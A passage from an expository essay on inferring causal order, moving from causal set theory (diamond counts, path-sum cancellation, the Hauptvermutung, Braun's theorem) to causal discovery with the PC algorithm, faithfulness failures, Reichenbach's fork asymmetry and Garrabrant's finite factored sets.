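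Adding or removing about one link in a thousand also visibly changed the diamond counts, though a three-layer fragment had to make up about 5 per cent of the elements before it clearly showed up in them. These results are mostly for two dimensions, and all the sprinklings used spacetimes whose light cones match those of flat spacetime, apart from cuts that changed the topology. The diamond counts also varied little between sprinklings of differently curved spacetimes, so they may be much more useful for detecting that an order fits no spacetime than for identifying which spacetime it fits.

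### Cancelling the layered orders

In quantum theory, every possible history contributes to the probability of an outcome. Each contribution is a complex number of size one, which one can picture as the hand of a dial. A quantity called the action sets its direction, and contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. For causal sets, physicists usually take the action that Benincasa and Dowker built from the same counts as their curvature estimator:

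$$\frac{I}{\hbar} = 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell_p}\right)^2\left(n - N_0 + 9N_1 - 16N_2 + 8N_3\right)$$

Here N<sub>0</sub> is the number of links in the whole set, N<sub>1</sub> the number of ordered pairs with one element in between, and so on. The length ℓ is the spacing of the elements, and ℓ<sub>p</sub> is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> metres.

A two-layer order has no diamonds except links, so its action depends only on n and N<sub>0</sub>. Each additional link turns the dial by the same angle θ, twice √(2/3)(ℓ/ℓ<sub>p</sub>)². With two layers of n/2 elements there are n²/4 possible links. Leaving one out contributes a factor of 1 to the sum and including it a factor of e<sup>−iθ</sup>, so the whole sum has size

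$$\left|1 + e^{-i\theta}\right|^{n^2/4} = \left(2\left|\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right|\right)^{n^2/4}$$

If the cosine is smaller than one half, the sum shrinks as n grows, even though the number of orders grows very quickly. For 100 elements spaced at 1.2 Planck lengths, about 10<sup>752</sup> orders sum to about 10<sup>−284</sup>. At a spacing of exactly one Planck length, the cancellation is too weak, and the total is about 10<sup>341</sup>.

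Loomis and Carlip proved in 2017 that two-layer orders cancel in this way. Carlip and colleagues give the condition as tan(θ/2) greater than about 1.76, close to the 1.73 from the simplified calculation. *Entropy and the Link Action in the Causal Set Path-Sum* (2020) extended the result to the three-layer orders, but with a shortened action that keeps only n and N<sub>0</sub>.

Carlip and colleagues showed that the full action, with the missing terms restored, suppresses three-layer orders just as strongly as the shortened one. In a large three-layer order, a bottom and a top element usually have many elements between them, so pairs with just one, two or three are rare. The probability that the number of such pairs reaches a fixed fraction of n² falls as 2 to the power of minus a constant times n³. This outweighs the growth in the number of orders, where the exponent grows only as n².

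Carlip and colleagues expect the argument to extend to orders with more layers, but some bad orders have no layers. Even if the contributions of all bad orders cancelled, someone would still have to show that those of spacetime-like orders do not.

In 2008, Graham Brightwell, Joe Henson and Surya instead restricted the sum to orders defined by two rankings of the elements. The typical large order of this kind looks like a sprinkling of a flat two-dimensional diamond, even without an action, because choosing two rankings at random amounts to sprinkling points with random light-ray coordinates. Flat spacetime emerges from the count only because restricting the orders this way already sets the dimension to two.

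Researchers who model agents face a similar excess of useless hypotheses. A causal graph with an arrow between every two variables can reproduce any probability distribution over them, so data alone can never rule it out. Researchers usually respond by preferring simpler graphs. Like a prior that favours spacetime-like orders, this preference is an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

The resemblance has limits. A typical three-layer order of 1,000 elements takes about 240,000 bits to describe, while a two-dimensional sprinkling takes at most about 8,500, so a preference for short descriptions would favour the sprinkling. But it would favour a regular grid even more, because one sentence can describe it. A prior on causal graphs also can't reproduce the cancellation, because probabilities are never negative. Complicated graphs are so numerous that they will dominate unless the prior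 gives each one a tiny probability.

### When do two spacetimes count as the same?

If an order passes every test, it fits essentially one spacetime, according to the central conjecture of causal set theory, called the *Hauptvermutung*. As *Emergence of spatial structure from causal sets* (2009) states the conjecture, if a causal set embeds faithfully in two spacetimes, the two must be approximately isometric, meaning that they have approximately the same geometry. An embedding is faithful if the light cones reproduce the order and the elements have uniform density, as in a sprinkling.

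*Out of Nowhere* (2020) says that "approximately isometric" seems as vague as the idea it was meant to clarify. Two surfaces are nearly the same if one can match their points so that all distances nearly agree. In spacetime, the natural counterpart of distance is elapsed time, which can be zero between events that are light years apart.

Müller (2025), in *On the Hauptvermutung of Causal Set Theory*, showed that whether the conjecture is true depends on how one measures the difference between two spacetimes. His first measure matches the events of the two spacetimes as well as possible and takes the largest remaining difference in elapsed time. By this measure, the conjecture is false for any finite number of elements.

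To prove this, Müller changes the scale of a spacetime inside a thin tube around a traveller's path. A larger scale makes the journey take longer but also increases the tube's volume, which he offsets by making the tube thinner. He can therefore lengthen the journey as much as he likes while keeping the tube's volume fixed and tiny. The light cones don't change. If the tube holds a billionth of the total volume, the chance that any of 1,000 sprinkled points lands in it is about one in a million. The two spacetimes then produce practically the same orders, though the traveller may age a century more in one than in the other.

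The conjecture fails even if the spacetimes must be empty of matter. Müller's second counterexample uses flat spacetimes in which space is closed and very small. Light circles such a space so quickly that almost any two events are ordered. Any fixed number of sprinkled points then almost certainly forms a single chain, and this remains true if the universe lasts twice as long.

Müller's other measure compares events by volume instead of time, using the volume of the region that precedes (or follows) exactly one of them. The thin tube hardly affects these volumes. Müller proved that the conjecture is true by this measure for evenly sampled spacetimes. For any desired closeness, some finite number of elements guarantees that two spacetimes with the same order are that close. He also proved that with infinitely many elements the two spacetimes must be identical, so no measure of closeness is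 needed. Mondino and Sämann (2025), in *Lorentzian Gromov-Hausdorff convergence and pre-compactness*, proved a version of the conjecture for sequences of causal sets that converge to two smooth spacetimes.

Another solution is to forbid geometry that varies on very small scales. The original proposal for causal sets included such a condition, but Müller found it hard to make precise. Madsen (2026), in *On the Uniqueness of Embeddings of Causal Sets*, uses a precise version. He assumes that both spacetimes bend only over distances much larger than the spacing of the elements, that element counts closely match volumes, and that longest chains give nearly correct elapsed times. At high density, random sprinklings almost always satisfy the conditions on counts and chains.

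The length of the longest chain between two elements depends only on the order, so it is the same in both spacetimes, and the elapsed times between the elements must therefore nearly agree. As in the curvature reconstruction, Madsen locates the elements in each small region by their times to a few reference elements. Comparing the locations in the two spacetimes gives a local change of coordinates, and averaging these changes over neighbouring elements produces a smooth map from one spacetime to the other. In four dimensions the error in the metric is at most of order ρ<sup>−1/10</sup>, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving this bound takes about a thousand times as many elements.

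This is the most direct support for the conjecture in the case of finite sprinklings. But Madsen assumes that the two spacetimes have the same dimension, density and curvature scale, so the theorem doesn't exclude a match between, say, a three-dimensional and a four-dimensional spacetime. In a region with an edge, the theorem doesn't cover a layer near the edge, and this layer doesn't get thinner as the density increases. Mirror images also remain indistinguishable, because a reflection changes neither the order nor the counts.

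### Braun's theorem

Luca Bombelli proposed in 2000 to compare spacetimes by the probabilities with which they produce each finite order. A finite order comes from picking k events independently, with the chance of picking an event in a region proportional to the region's volume, and numbering them in the order of picking. A k-by-k grid records the result, with a one in row i and column j if event i causally precedes event j, and a zero otherwise. Braun's theorem, in *Spacetime reconstruction by order and number*, shows that two spacetimes have the same geometry if they give every grid the same probability, for every k.

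For k = 2, the only information is the probability that the first event precedes the second, which is 1/20 in a flat four-dimensional diamond. The dimension formula uses only this probability. Larger grids also include the probabilities of more complicated patterns, and the theorem requires all of them.

The two spacetimes must have the same finite volume and the same dimension, which must be at least three. They must be distinguishing, as in Malament's theorem, and also reflecting, which means that the past of an event x contains the past of an event y exactly when the future of y contains the future of x. Finally, to rule out certain missing events, any infinite sequence in which each event precedes the next, and all precede some fixed event, must converge to an event of the spacetime. The last three conditions hold in the standard well-behaved case, where every causal diamond is compact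 and causal order never runs in a circle.

The proof starts from an infinite sequence of random events. With probability one, the sequence comes arbitrarily close to every event, and the share of its members in any region equals that region's share of the volume. Equal probabilities for all finite grids imply equal probabilities for infinite ones, so Braun can find a sequence with these properties in each spacetime such that both produce exactly the same infinite grid. Pairing the nth event of one sequence with the nth event of the other preserves order, and because no events are missing, he can extend the pairing to the whole of both spacetimes. By Malament's theorem, the geometries then agree up to the local scale, and the equal shares imply that the scale agrees too.

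Braun describes the result as a weak form of a conjecture by Bombelli, which uses unnumbered orders instead of grids. But the conjecture, as Braun states it, seems to follow from his theorem under the same assumptions, because the unnumbered probabilities determine the numbered ones. The events are picked independently from the same distribution, so all numberings of an order are equally likely. For example, an order in which one event precedes two unordered ones has three distinct numberings, so each of the three grids has a third of the order's probability.

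A larger gap between the theorem and the *Hauptvermutung* is that the theorem compares probabilities, while a physicist has a single causal set. One can estimate the probabilities for small k from a set with a million elements by repeatedly picking k of them at random, but the estimates are inexact and become useless for large k. The theorem doesn't say how similar two geometries are when their probabilities only nearly agree. Müller's tube shows that they can differ enormously in elapsed time, even though it changes the probabilities for 1,000 events by at most about one part in a million.

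### Uneven sampling

Braun's second theorem drops the assumption that every region's chance is proportional to its volume. Suppose the sampling density varies from place to place as e<sup>V</sup>, for some function V. Then the grid probabilities, for all k together, determine only the combination

$$e^{2V/d}\, g$$

where g is the metric and d the dimension. Denser sampling therefore looks the same as longer durations, as it did for the unevenly sprinkled causal set in the previous section. The theorem adds that no amount of further data of the same kind would help, since even the exact probability of every finite order leaves density and scale entangled. Someone has to know how the events were chosen.

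An agent whose observations over-represent some situations has a similar problem. Suppose the islander made an entry on every windy day but on only half of the calm days. The notebook has as many windy days as calm ones, and the ferry is late on 50 per cent of the days recorded. In fact, two days in three are calm and the ferry is late on 40 per cent of all days. The islander cannot tell this from the notebook. The figures within windy days and within calm days are still correct, so ferry and stall remain independent given the wind.

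But uneven sampling can do more damage to the agent's data than to the physicist's. Whether one event precedes another doesn't depend on which other events are in the sample, so the order is right even when the scale is wrong. Whether two variables look independent, however, can depend on which cases were recorded. If the islander wrote only on days when the ferry was late or the stall was closed, the 4 windy days when the ferry was on time and the stall was open would be missing. On the remaining windy days, the stall would be closed on 80 per cent of those when the ferry was late and on all of those when it was on time. The ferry and the stall would then look dependent even when the wind is known, and someone who trusted the notebook would look for a causal connection that doesn't exist.

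## Inferring order among variables already chosen

The physicist's grid of ones and zeros records the direction of every relation. Suppose someone erases the directions and keeps only a list of which pairs are ordered. This is the weakest data from which one could hope to recover an order, but it is often enough to determine everything except which end is the past.

### Relations without directions

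Four elements form a row, a–b–c–d, in which only neighbours are related. Each of the three relations can point either way, which gives eight combinations, but transitivity rules out six. If a came before b and b before c, then a would come before c, but a and c are unrelated. So b comes either before both its neighbours or after both, and the same is true of c. If b comes after a and c, then c comes before b and therefore before d. The only other possibility is the reverse.

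The mathematician Tibor Gallai proved in 1967 that the same holds for every pattern of relations that cannot be decomposed. A pattern is decomposable if it contains a group of two or more elements, but not all of them, such that every element outside the group is related to all its members or to none. Without such a group, there are at most two ways to direct the relations transitively, and if there are two, one is the reverse of the other. Some patterns cannot be directed transitively at all. In a ring of five elements, each related only to its two neighbours, elements that come before both neighbours would have to alternate with elements that come after both, which is impossible with an odd number.

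*Chains and Unique Transitive Orientations of Prime Graphs* (Brignall, Mandrick and Vatter, 2026) gives a short proof using the same rule as the four-element example: when two relations share an element and their other ends are unrelated, the direction of one fixes the direction of the other. The rule does not directly apply to three elements that are all related to one another. But the paper shows that, in a pattern that cannot be decomposed, one can get from any relation to any other by applying the rule repeatedly through other elements.

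The five-event example from the start is decomposable, because a is related to all of b, c, d and e. Those four form a row, b–d–c–e, which can be oriented in two ways. Event a can come before all of them or after all of them, so four orders fit the undirected relations. *Graph Orientations and Linear Extensions* (2014) notes that, in general, the number of orders depends on how the pattern decomposes.

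In a large sprinkling of a flat two-dimensional diamond, nearly all the troublesome groups are pairs of elements with no third element between them in either light-ray coordinate. On average, only one such pair is ordered, however many elements there are. Apart from such ordered pairs, the undirected relations typically fix the whole order up to reversal.

Robert Latzer obtained a similar result for flat spacetime in 1972. Suppose we know which pairs of events a light signal could connect, but not which event in each pair would send it. The only rearrangements of events that preserve these connections are the ones in Zeeman's theorem, mirror images, and combinations of these with a reversal of time.

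A partial order alone cannot determine which end is the past, because its reverse is also a partial order. Probabilities can sometimes determine the direction.

### How a common effect reveals direction

Dependence between two variables is symmetric. If learning that the ferry is late makes wind more likely, then learning that it is windy makes a late ferry more likely. Inferring the direction of causation from independence tests alone therefore requires at least three variables.

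Suppose the islander's notebook also has a column for engine faults on the ferry. The numbers of windy, calm and late days are the same as before.

| | Late, fault | Late, no fault | On time, fault | On time, no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Calm | 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 | 100 |
| All days | 36 | 64 | 4 | 96 | 200 |

The ferry's engine has a fault on 20 of the 100 windy days and 20 of the 100 calm days, so wind and faults are independent. Among the days when the ferry is late, however, there is a fault on 20 of the 80 windy ones (25 per cent) and 16 of the 20 calm ones (80 per cent). If the ferry is late on a calm day, wind can't be the cause, so a fault becomes the likely explanation.

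The ferry is a collider, a variable with arrows from two others, in this case wind and faults. If both arrows were reversed, the ferry would be a common cause. Wind and faults would then be dependent, and would become independent given the ferry, which is the opposite of what the notebook shows. Independence data can therefore distinguish an order from its reverse.

The extra column also rules out an explanation the original records allowed, that late ferries cause the wind. Ferries are clearly late more often on days with an engine fault, so if lateness caused wind, those days would be windier, and they aren't.

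The general procedure has three steps. Its best-known version, the PC algorithm, takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour.

The first step is to find which variables are directly connected. One starts by connecting every pair, then removes a connection whenever the two variables are independent given some set of the others, which may be the empty set. It is important to record that set. Wind and faults lose their connection because they are independent given the empty set. Wind and ferry stay connected because the ferry is late more often on windy days (80 per cent) than on calm ones (20 per cent), and this remains true on days without a fault (75 and 5 per cent). Faults and ferry stay connected for a similar reason.

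The next step is to find colliders. Whenever two unconnected variables share a neighbour, one checks whether that neighbour is in the set that made them independent. If it isn't, it is a collider, and the arrows from both variables point to it. The set for wind and faults was empty, so their shared neighbour, the ferry, is a collider.

The last step uses these arrows to orient other connections. Suppose the post comes by ferry, and the islander records whether it is late. Wind and late post are dependent, but they are independent given the ferry, so the ferry is not a collider between them. An arrow already runs from wind to ferry, so the connection between ferry and post must point towards the post. Another rule uses the ban on cycles. If X causes Y, Y causes Z, and X and Z are connected, the arrow between them must run from X to Z.

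The procedure can't determine the direction of the arrow between the market stall and the wind. The stall is connected only to the wind, and no arrow points to the wind, so neither rule applies. The records are therefore consistent with the stall's closing causing the wind. One remedy is to record another variable that is correlated with the stall but not with the wind, such as the stallholder's health. The stall would then be a collider, with an arrow pointing to it from the wind. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, cites a theorem that some further pattern of correlations could always settle an undecided arrow, but he points out that the variables needed are not guaranteed to exist. The alternative is to intervene by closing the stall and checking whether the wind changes.

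### Graphs that fit the same independences

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same connections and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are unconnected. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z have the same connections and no colliders, so no amount of data on independence can distinguish them. In all three, X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y.

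With three variables, one can count all the graphs by hand:

| Connected pairs | Graphs | Distinguishable classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 12 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 11 |

Exactly two of the three pairs of variables can be connected in three ways, each of which allows four graphs. One of the four has a collider and is equivalent to no other graph, and the remaining three are equivalent to each other. When all three pairs are connected, there are no independences, so the data are consistent with every ordering of the variables. Of the 24 graphs that contain any arrows, only the three with a collider between unconnected causes are fully determined by the independences.

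This ambiguity differs from the one in Gallai's theorem, where knowing one direction settles all the others. In a causal graph, some arrows may be certain while others remain open, as with the ferry and the stall, and learning the direction of one open arrow may reveal nothing about another.

The count also assumes that the list of variables includes every common cause. In Papineau's example, anxiety and weight are independent, but both are correlated with high blood pressure. The procedure makes blood pressure a collider, so anxiety seems to cause it. But if social class affects both anxiety and blood pressure, the same correlations can arise without anxiety affecting blood pressure. We can still conclude that high blood pressure doesn't cause anxiety, because if it did, anxiety would also be correlated with weight.

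Selection can also create correlations, as it did when the islander wrote only on days when the ferry was late or the stall was closed. In that case, the ferry and the stall both affected whether a day entered the notebook. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) notes that fixing a common effect often makes its causes dependent.

Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*, work out how much ambiguity remains when both hidden causes and selection are possible. They convert each causal graph into a simplified diagram of the observed variables. Two graphs produce the same diagram exactly when no experiment on the observed variables could tell them apart. Without experiments, even graphs with different diagrams can be indistinguishable. For example, two fair coins might agree in every record because a hidden cause sets both,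 or because someone threw away the records in which they disagreed. The data would be identical, but setting one coin by hand would reveal the difference.

A probability distribution can contain information about causal structure beyond its independences. Carey et al. point out that three variables can have any joint distribution if they share a single hidden cause, but not if each pair has its own separate hidden cause. For example, if three coins always match, sometimes all heads and sometimes all tails, the second explanation is ruled out, even though neither explanation implies any independence. The PC algorithm can't use this information because it only tests for independences.

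The choice of variables also matters. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one variable is a function of others, such as their average, generally no causal graph matches all the independences among them. Recording variables too rarely can also distort the inferred graph.

### When faithfulness fails

Even with the right variables, the procedure must assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality and Semantic Separation* that connected variables can also be independent by accident, when influences along different paths cancel.

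Suppose wind lengthens the ferry crossing by ten minutes but also keeps day-trippers at home, and the shorter queue saves ten minutes of boarding. Wind and arrival time are then uncorrelated, so the first step removes the connection between them. Because they seem independent when the number of passengers is ignored, the second step wrongly treats that number as a collider and draws an arrow to it from arrival time. Since crowded ferries arrive later, the islander would conclude that late arrivals attract day-trippers.

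If causal strengths vary continuously and independently, exact cancellation has probability zero. But with limited data, near-cancellation causes the same errors. If the shorter queue saved nine minutes instead of ten, the remaining effect of one minute could easily be too small to distinguish from chance variation. Chance alone produces correlations of about 0.07 in 200 records and about 0.01 in 8,000. A stricter assumption, strong faithfulness, therefore requires every dependence implied by the graph to exceed some threshold λ. Caroline Uhler and colleagues proved in 2013 that, for several types of graph with linear effects, the share of models that meet any fixed threshold falls exponentially as the graph grows.

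In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) measured the problem for nonlinear effects. They generated random models with six variables, each connected to one other on average. Only about half of these models met a threshold of 0.03, and about a fifth met 0.1. The proportions were lower for denser graphs and for larger ones.

Next they tested how much this worsens the results under unusually favourable conditions. They generated 90 data sets from graphs with five variables and about five arrows, using small random neural networks to compute the effects and adding normally distributed noise. To recover the graphs, they fitted networks of the same kind and scored every possible graph, so the search could not miss the right one.

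| Records per data set | Data sets with the correct equivalence class, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

Increasing the data from 2,500 to 8,000 records led to just one more success. With 8,000 records, almost a quarter of the connections were still wrong on average, counting wrong directions as errors. In ten data sets that Olko and his co-authors examined more closely, an average of 45.5 graphs scored significantly better than the true graph with 800 records, and an average of 1.3 did with 8,000.

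Four published methods that use neural networks also did badly. On graphs with ten variables, they scored between 0.52 and 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match, and more data did not consistently improve their scores.

It is less clear how much of this is due to faithfulness. Across 90 models, methods made fewer errors when the estimated threshold was higher, but the rank correlation was only −0.46, so other things must also matter. The threshold estimate relies on rank correlations, which can be zero for a strong U-shaped dependence, so it may count some models as unfaithful when they aren't. Real systems may also behave differently from random neural networks. Still, the five-variable experiment is hard to dismiss, because the fitted networks matched the true ones and the search was exhaustive.

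Physicists working with causal sets don't face the problem of relations too weak to notice, because two elements are either ordered or not.

### Why are causes independent?

The islander could identify the ferry as a common effect because wind and engine faults were independent. Probability theory doesn't require separate causes to be independent, or separate effects of one cause to be correlated. We can imagine a world where separate causes are correlated and separate effects of one cause are independent.

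Hans Reichenbach took up this question in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. He proposed that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause and are independent given that cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors often eat together. If the food is bad on 10 per cent of nights, and each actor independently falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights, both are ill on 7.3 per cent of nights. The figure would be 2.9 per cent if their illnesses were independent overall.

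Reichenbach claimed that many correlations can be accounted for in this way by an earlier event but not by a later one, while the reverse rarely or never happens. He proposed to define the direction from cause to effect by this asymmetry and traced the asymmetry to the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system doesn't decrease. The encyclopedia's supplement, *The Fork Asymmetry and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, illustrates the idea with footprints on a beach. Sand doesn't arrange itself into footprints, so someone must have walked there earlier. A correlation is also a kind of order, because if the probabilities of two events are fixed, the entropy of their joint distribution is highest when they are independent. Reichenbach therefore looked for its origin in the past.

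Paul Horwich objected that we also infer past events from disorder, as when a pile of rubble suggests that someone bombed the city. Frank Arntzenius raised a deeper problem. In classical mechanics, the exact state at one time determines the exact state at every later time, so the microscopic states in which the food is bad evolve into a definite set of states by the next morning. This set accounts for the correlation between the illnesses just as well as the bad food does, but it is a later event. One reply is that the set is a jumble with nothing in common except its past, so it doesn't count as an event. The encyclopedia says that statistical mechanics provides no principled reason why only the later set should be a jumble.

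Some correlations have no causal explanation. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so both tend to be high in the same years. An agent that learns from one long record has to allow for such trends before applying any of these methods.

Modern methods infer causal direction from colliders. They can't infer it from common causes, which they can't distinguish from chains. These methods require the outside influences on different variables, which a causal graph treats as noise, to be independent of one another. The usual explanation for this independence is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* argues that, given such a beginning, the present large-scale state of the world makes the effects of an intervention spread into the future but not into the past. This asymmetry appears only in a coarse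 description, and someone who tracked every particle would not find it.

Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, illustrates the direction of causation with a stone that falls into a pond. If we imagine that the stone had not fallen but keep the pond's past as it was, the water stays calm. We could instead keep the pond's future as it was, with ripples spreading from where the stone landed. The laws of mechanics allow this too, but the water would earlier have had to move in just the right way to produce ripples without a stone. We reject that history as implausible because ponds settle down as time passes, and they do so because entropy was lower in the past. Rovelli concludes that the increase of entropy is the only source of the direction of causation, since the basic laws don't distinguish past from future.

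### Initial states that know nothing of the law

*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015) derives both the increase of entropy and an asymmetry between cause and effect from the single assumption that a system's initial state s and the law D that governs it are independent. Here, independence means that knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. The complexity K of a state is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

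If D is reversible, the complexity of the state can't decrease, apart from a small constant:

$$K(s) = K(s \mid D) = K(D(s) \mid D) \le K(D(s))$$

The first equality is the assumption itself. The second holds because anyone who knows D can calculate the final state from the initial one and vice versa. The inequality holds because extra information never makes the shortest description longer.

For example, suppose 600 particles fill a 20-by-30 block of cells in the corner of a 100-by-100 grid. Describing this state takes little more than the two side lengths, or about nine bits. After the particles have mixed, a typical arrangement takes more than 3,000 bits to describe. But anyone who knows D can describe the mixed state briefly, as the result of applying D to the block. The final state therefore depends on the law in a way that the initial state does not.

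The same assumption suggests that the probabilities of a cause contain no information about how the effect depends on it, while the probabilities of an effect may contain information about how the cause depends on the effect. This difference can reveal which of two variables is the cause, which independence tests alone can't do. Let X and N be two independent fair coin tosses, each scored 0 or 1, and let Y = X + N. The noise N has the same distribution whatever X is. But if we try to predict X from Y, the uncertainty depends on Y: X is certain if Y is 0 or 2, but could be 0 or 1 if Y is 1. Only the direction from X to Y therefore fits a model in which a variable equals a function of its cause plus independent noise. This method fails when the effect depends linearly on the cause and both the cause and the noise follow a normal distribution, because then both directions fit.

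*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes an object scattering an orderly beam of particles. Only the outgoing particles contain information about the object. Janzing and his co-authors warn that measuring entropy directly could give the wrong direction of time here, because the positions of the particles alone may become less evenly spread after scattering, which lowers their entropy.

This result shows that the arrows of entropy and causation can have a common origin, but it assumes that initial states are independent of the law, which already distinguishes the two ends of time. If Janzing and his co-authors had assumed this of final states instead, the same proof would have shown that complexity never increases. We still need to explain why initial states, and not final ones, are independent of the law, and the usual answer is the low entropy of the early universe.

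### A world without the asymmetry

Suppose a molecule from a hot gas collides with a molecule of different mass from a cold gas, and assume for simplicity that their speeds don't affect the chance of a collision. Their velocities are independent before the collision. Afterwards, each velocity depends on both earlier ones, and the two later velocities are correlated. If someone records both earlier velocities and one later one, the procedure classifies the later velocity as a common effect of the earlier two, with arrows that point forward in time.

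Now suppose both gases have the same temperature, so they are already at equilibrium. The velocities before the collision are still independent, and the procedure again gives arrows that point forward. But at equilibrium the velocities after the collision are independent too. Someone who records both later velocities and one earlier velocity will find the same pattern in reverse, so the procedure will make the earlier velocity a common effect of the two later ones.

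In a world at equilibrium everywhere, arrows into the past would be as common as arrows into the future. An observer could still discover which variables are connected, but the direction of the arrows would depend on which velocities the observer happened to record.

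## Inferring order when the variables are not given

Someone chose the columns for wind, ferry and stall in the islander's notebook, and a different choice can change the answer. Suppose each record is a two-digit code: 00, 01, 10 or 11. One researcher describes each code by its first digit X and its second digit Y, finds that the two are dependent, and connects them. Another uses X and V, where V is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match, and may find that X and V are independent and draw no connection. Both pairs of variables fully identify the code.

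One remedy is to consider every variable that the states allow, rather than start from a given list. A variable sorts the states into groups, so four states allow 15 variables and eight allow 4,140. Many of these variables are functions of one another, and causal graphs work poorly with such variables.

### Variables that are functions of others

*Factored Space Models* illustrates the problem using the mean of several quantities and a noisy reading of that mean. The quantities could be the numbers on two dice, and the reading could come from someone across the room who sometimes gets the mean wrong. The obvious graph has an arrow from each die to the mean and one from the mean to the reading.

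The PC algorithm can't find this graph. It correctly removes the connection between each die and the reading, because they are independent given the mean. But it also removes the connection between the mean and the reading, because the two dice determine the mean, so the mean and the reading are independent given the dice. The reading ends up with no connections, which would make it independent of everything, even though it usually matches the mean.

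With all 15 variables on the four codes, the algorithm removes every connection. One of the variables is the code itself, and given the code, all the others are constant. A constant is independent of everything, so the algorithm removes the connections among them. It also removes the code's connections, because any two of X, Y and V determine the code.

*Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the language of graphs. A variable is independent of itself only if it is constant, so "Y is a function of X" means the same as "Y is independent of itself given X". The standard rules for reasoning about independence in graphs don't allow statements like "A is independent of A".

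### Factors and histories

Garrabrant replaces the graph with a factorization, which is a collection of nonconstant variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values corresponds to exactly one state. A factored set is a set of states together with one factorization.

Two coins have four states: HH, HT, TH and TT. "First coin" and "second coin" factor this set, and so do "first coin" and "do the coins match?". "First coin" and "are both heads?" do not, because no state has tails on the first coin and heads on both. Four states have three factorizations with two factors each, plus a trivial one whose only factor is the state itself. Six states have 61 factorizations, and twelve have more than 13 million. Seven states have only the trivial one, because the number of states must equal the product of the numbers of values each factor can take, and seven is prime. Garrabrant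 added this sequence to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences in 2021.

In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant suggests thinking of factors as independent sources of randomness. They act as the noise in a causal graph, and other variables are built from them.

The history of a variable, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. With the two coins as factors, the histories are:

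| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| First coin | First coin |
| Second coin | Second coin |
| Do the coins match? | Both coins |
| Number of heads | Both coins |
| A question with only one possible answer | None |

In structural time, X is before Y if H(Y) contains every factor in H(X), and strictly before Y if H(Y) also contains at least one other factor. The first coin is therefore strictly before the question of whether the coins match, while the two coins are unordered. X and Y are structurally independent if their histories share no factors, as with the two coins.

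"Do the coins match?" and "number of heads" have the same history, so each is before the other in the weaker sense, and only the strict relation is a partial order. A coarse version of a variable is never later than the detailed one. For example, any factors that fix the number of heads also fix whether there are any heads.

Structural independence alone can define this order. In a factored set, X is before Y exactly when every variable structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X.

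*Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of a talk Garrabrant gave while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares histories to past light cones. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the cells of the initial board. After one step, a cell's history is a square of 9 initial cells, and after two steps a square of 25. Garrabrant built small patterns to check that every cell in these squares can affect the later cell's state. One cell's state is before another's exactly when its square fits inside the other's, which happens exactly when an influence spreading one cell per step can get from the first to the second. Structural time here therefore matches a causal order with square light cones.

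The match depends on the rules of the game, which make influence spread step by step. In general, structural time contains less information about causes. Suppose ten sealed envelopes contain independent random numbers. Ann reads three of them and Ben reads all ten. What Ann knows is strictly before what Ben knows, whether Ann told Ben her three numbers, Ben told them to Ann, or the two never spoke. "Before" means only that the basic facts the first variable depends on are some of the facts the second depends on.

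### Conditional history

Learning something can make independent variables dependent, as the late ferry did with wind and engine faults. To account for this, Garrabrant defines the history of X given an event E as the smallest set H of factors that passes two tests:

- Within E, the factors in H fix the value of X.
- Anyone who takes the values of the factors in H from one state in E, and the values of all other factors from another state in E, again gets a state in E.

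The second test is the rectangle condition. We arrange the states in a grid, with a row for each combination of values in H and a column for each combination of the other values. E must consist of all the cells where certain rows meet certain columns.

Let E be the event that the two coins match, which contains HH and TT. Taking the first coin from HH and the second from TT gives HT, which is outside E, so neither coin alone satisfies the rectangle condition. The empty set satisfies it but doesn't fix the value of either coin. The history of each coin given E is therefore both coins. Because these histories overlap, the coins are not structurally independent given E, although they are without that condition.

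Without the rectangle condition, there would be no smallest set. Within E, both coins show the same face, so the first coin's value is fixed by the set containing only the first coin and also by the set containing only the second. These sets share no elements, so neither contains the other.

Conditioning can also shrink a history. The event that the first coin shows heads is a rectangle, and given this event, the second coin alone determines whether the coins match.

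X and Y are structurally independent given a variable Z if, for every value z of Z, the history of X given z and the history of Y given z share no factor.

### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects structural independence to probability. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors mutually independent. Structural independence therefore requires the equation that the islander's records satisfied to hold whatever probabilities we give the factors. *Factored Space Models* describes the theorem as generalizing the corresponding one for causal graphs.

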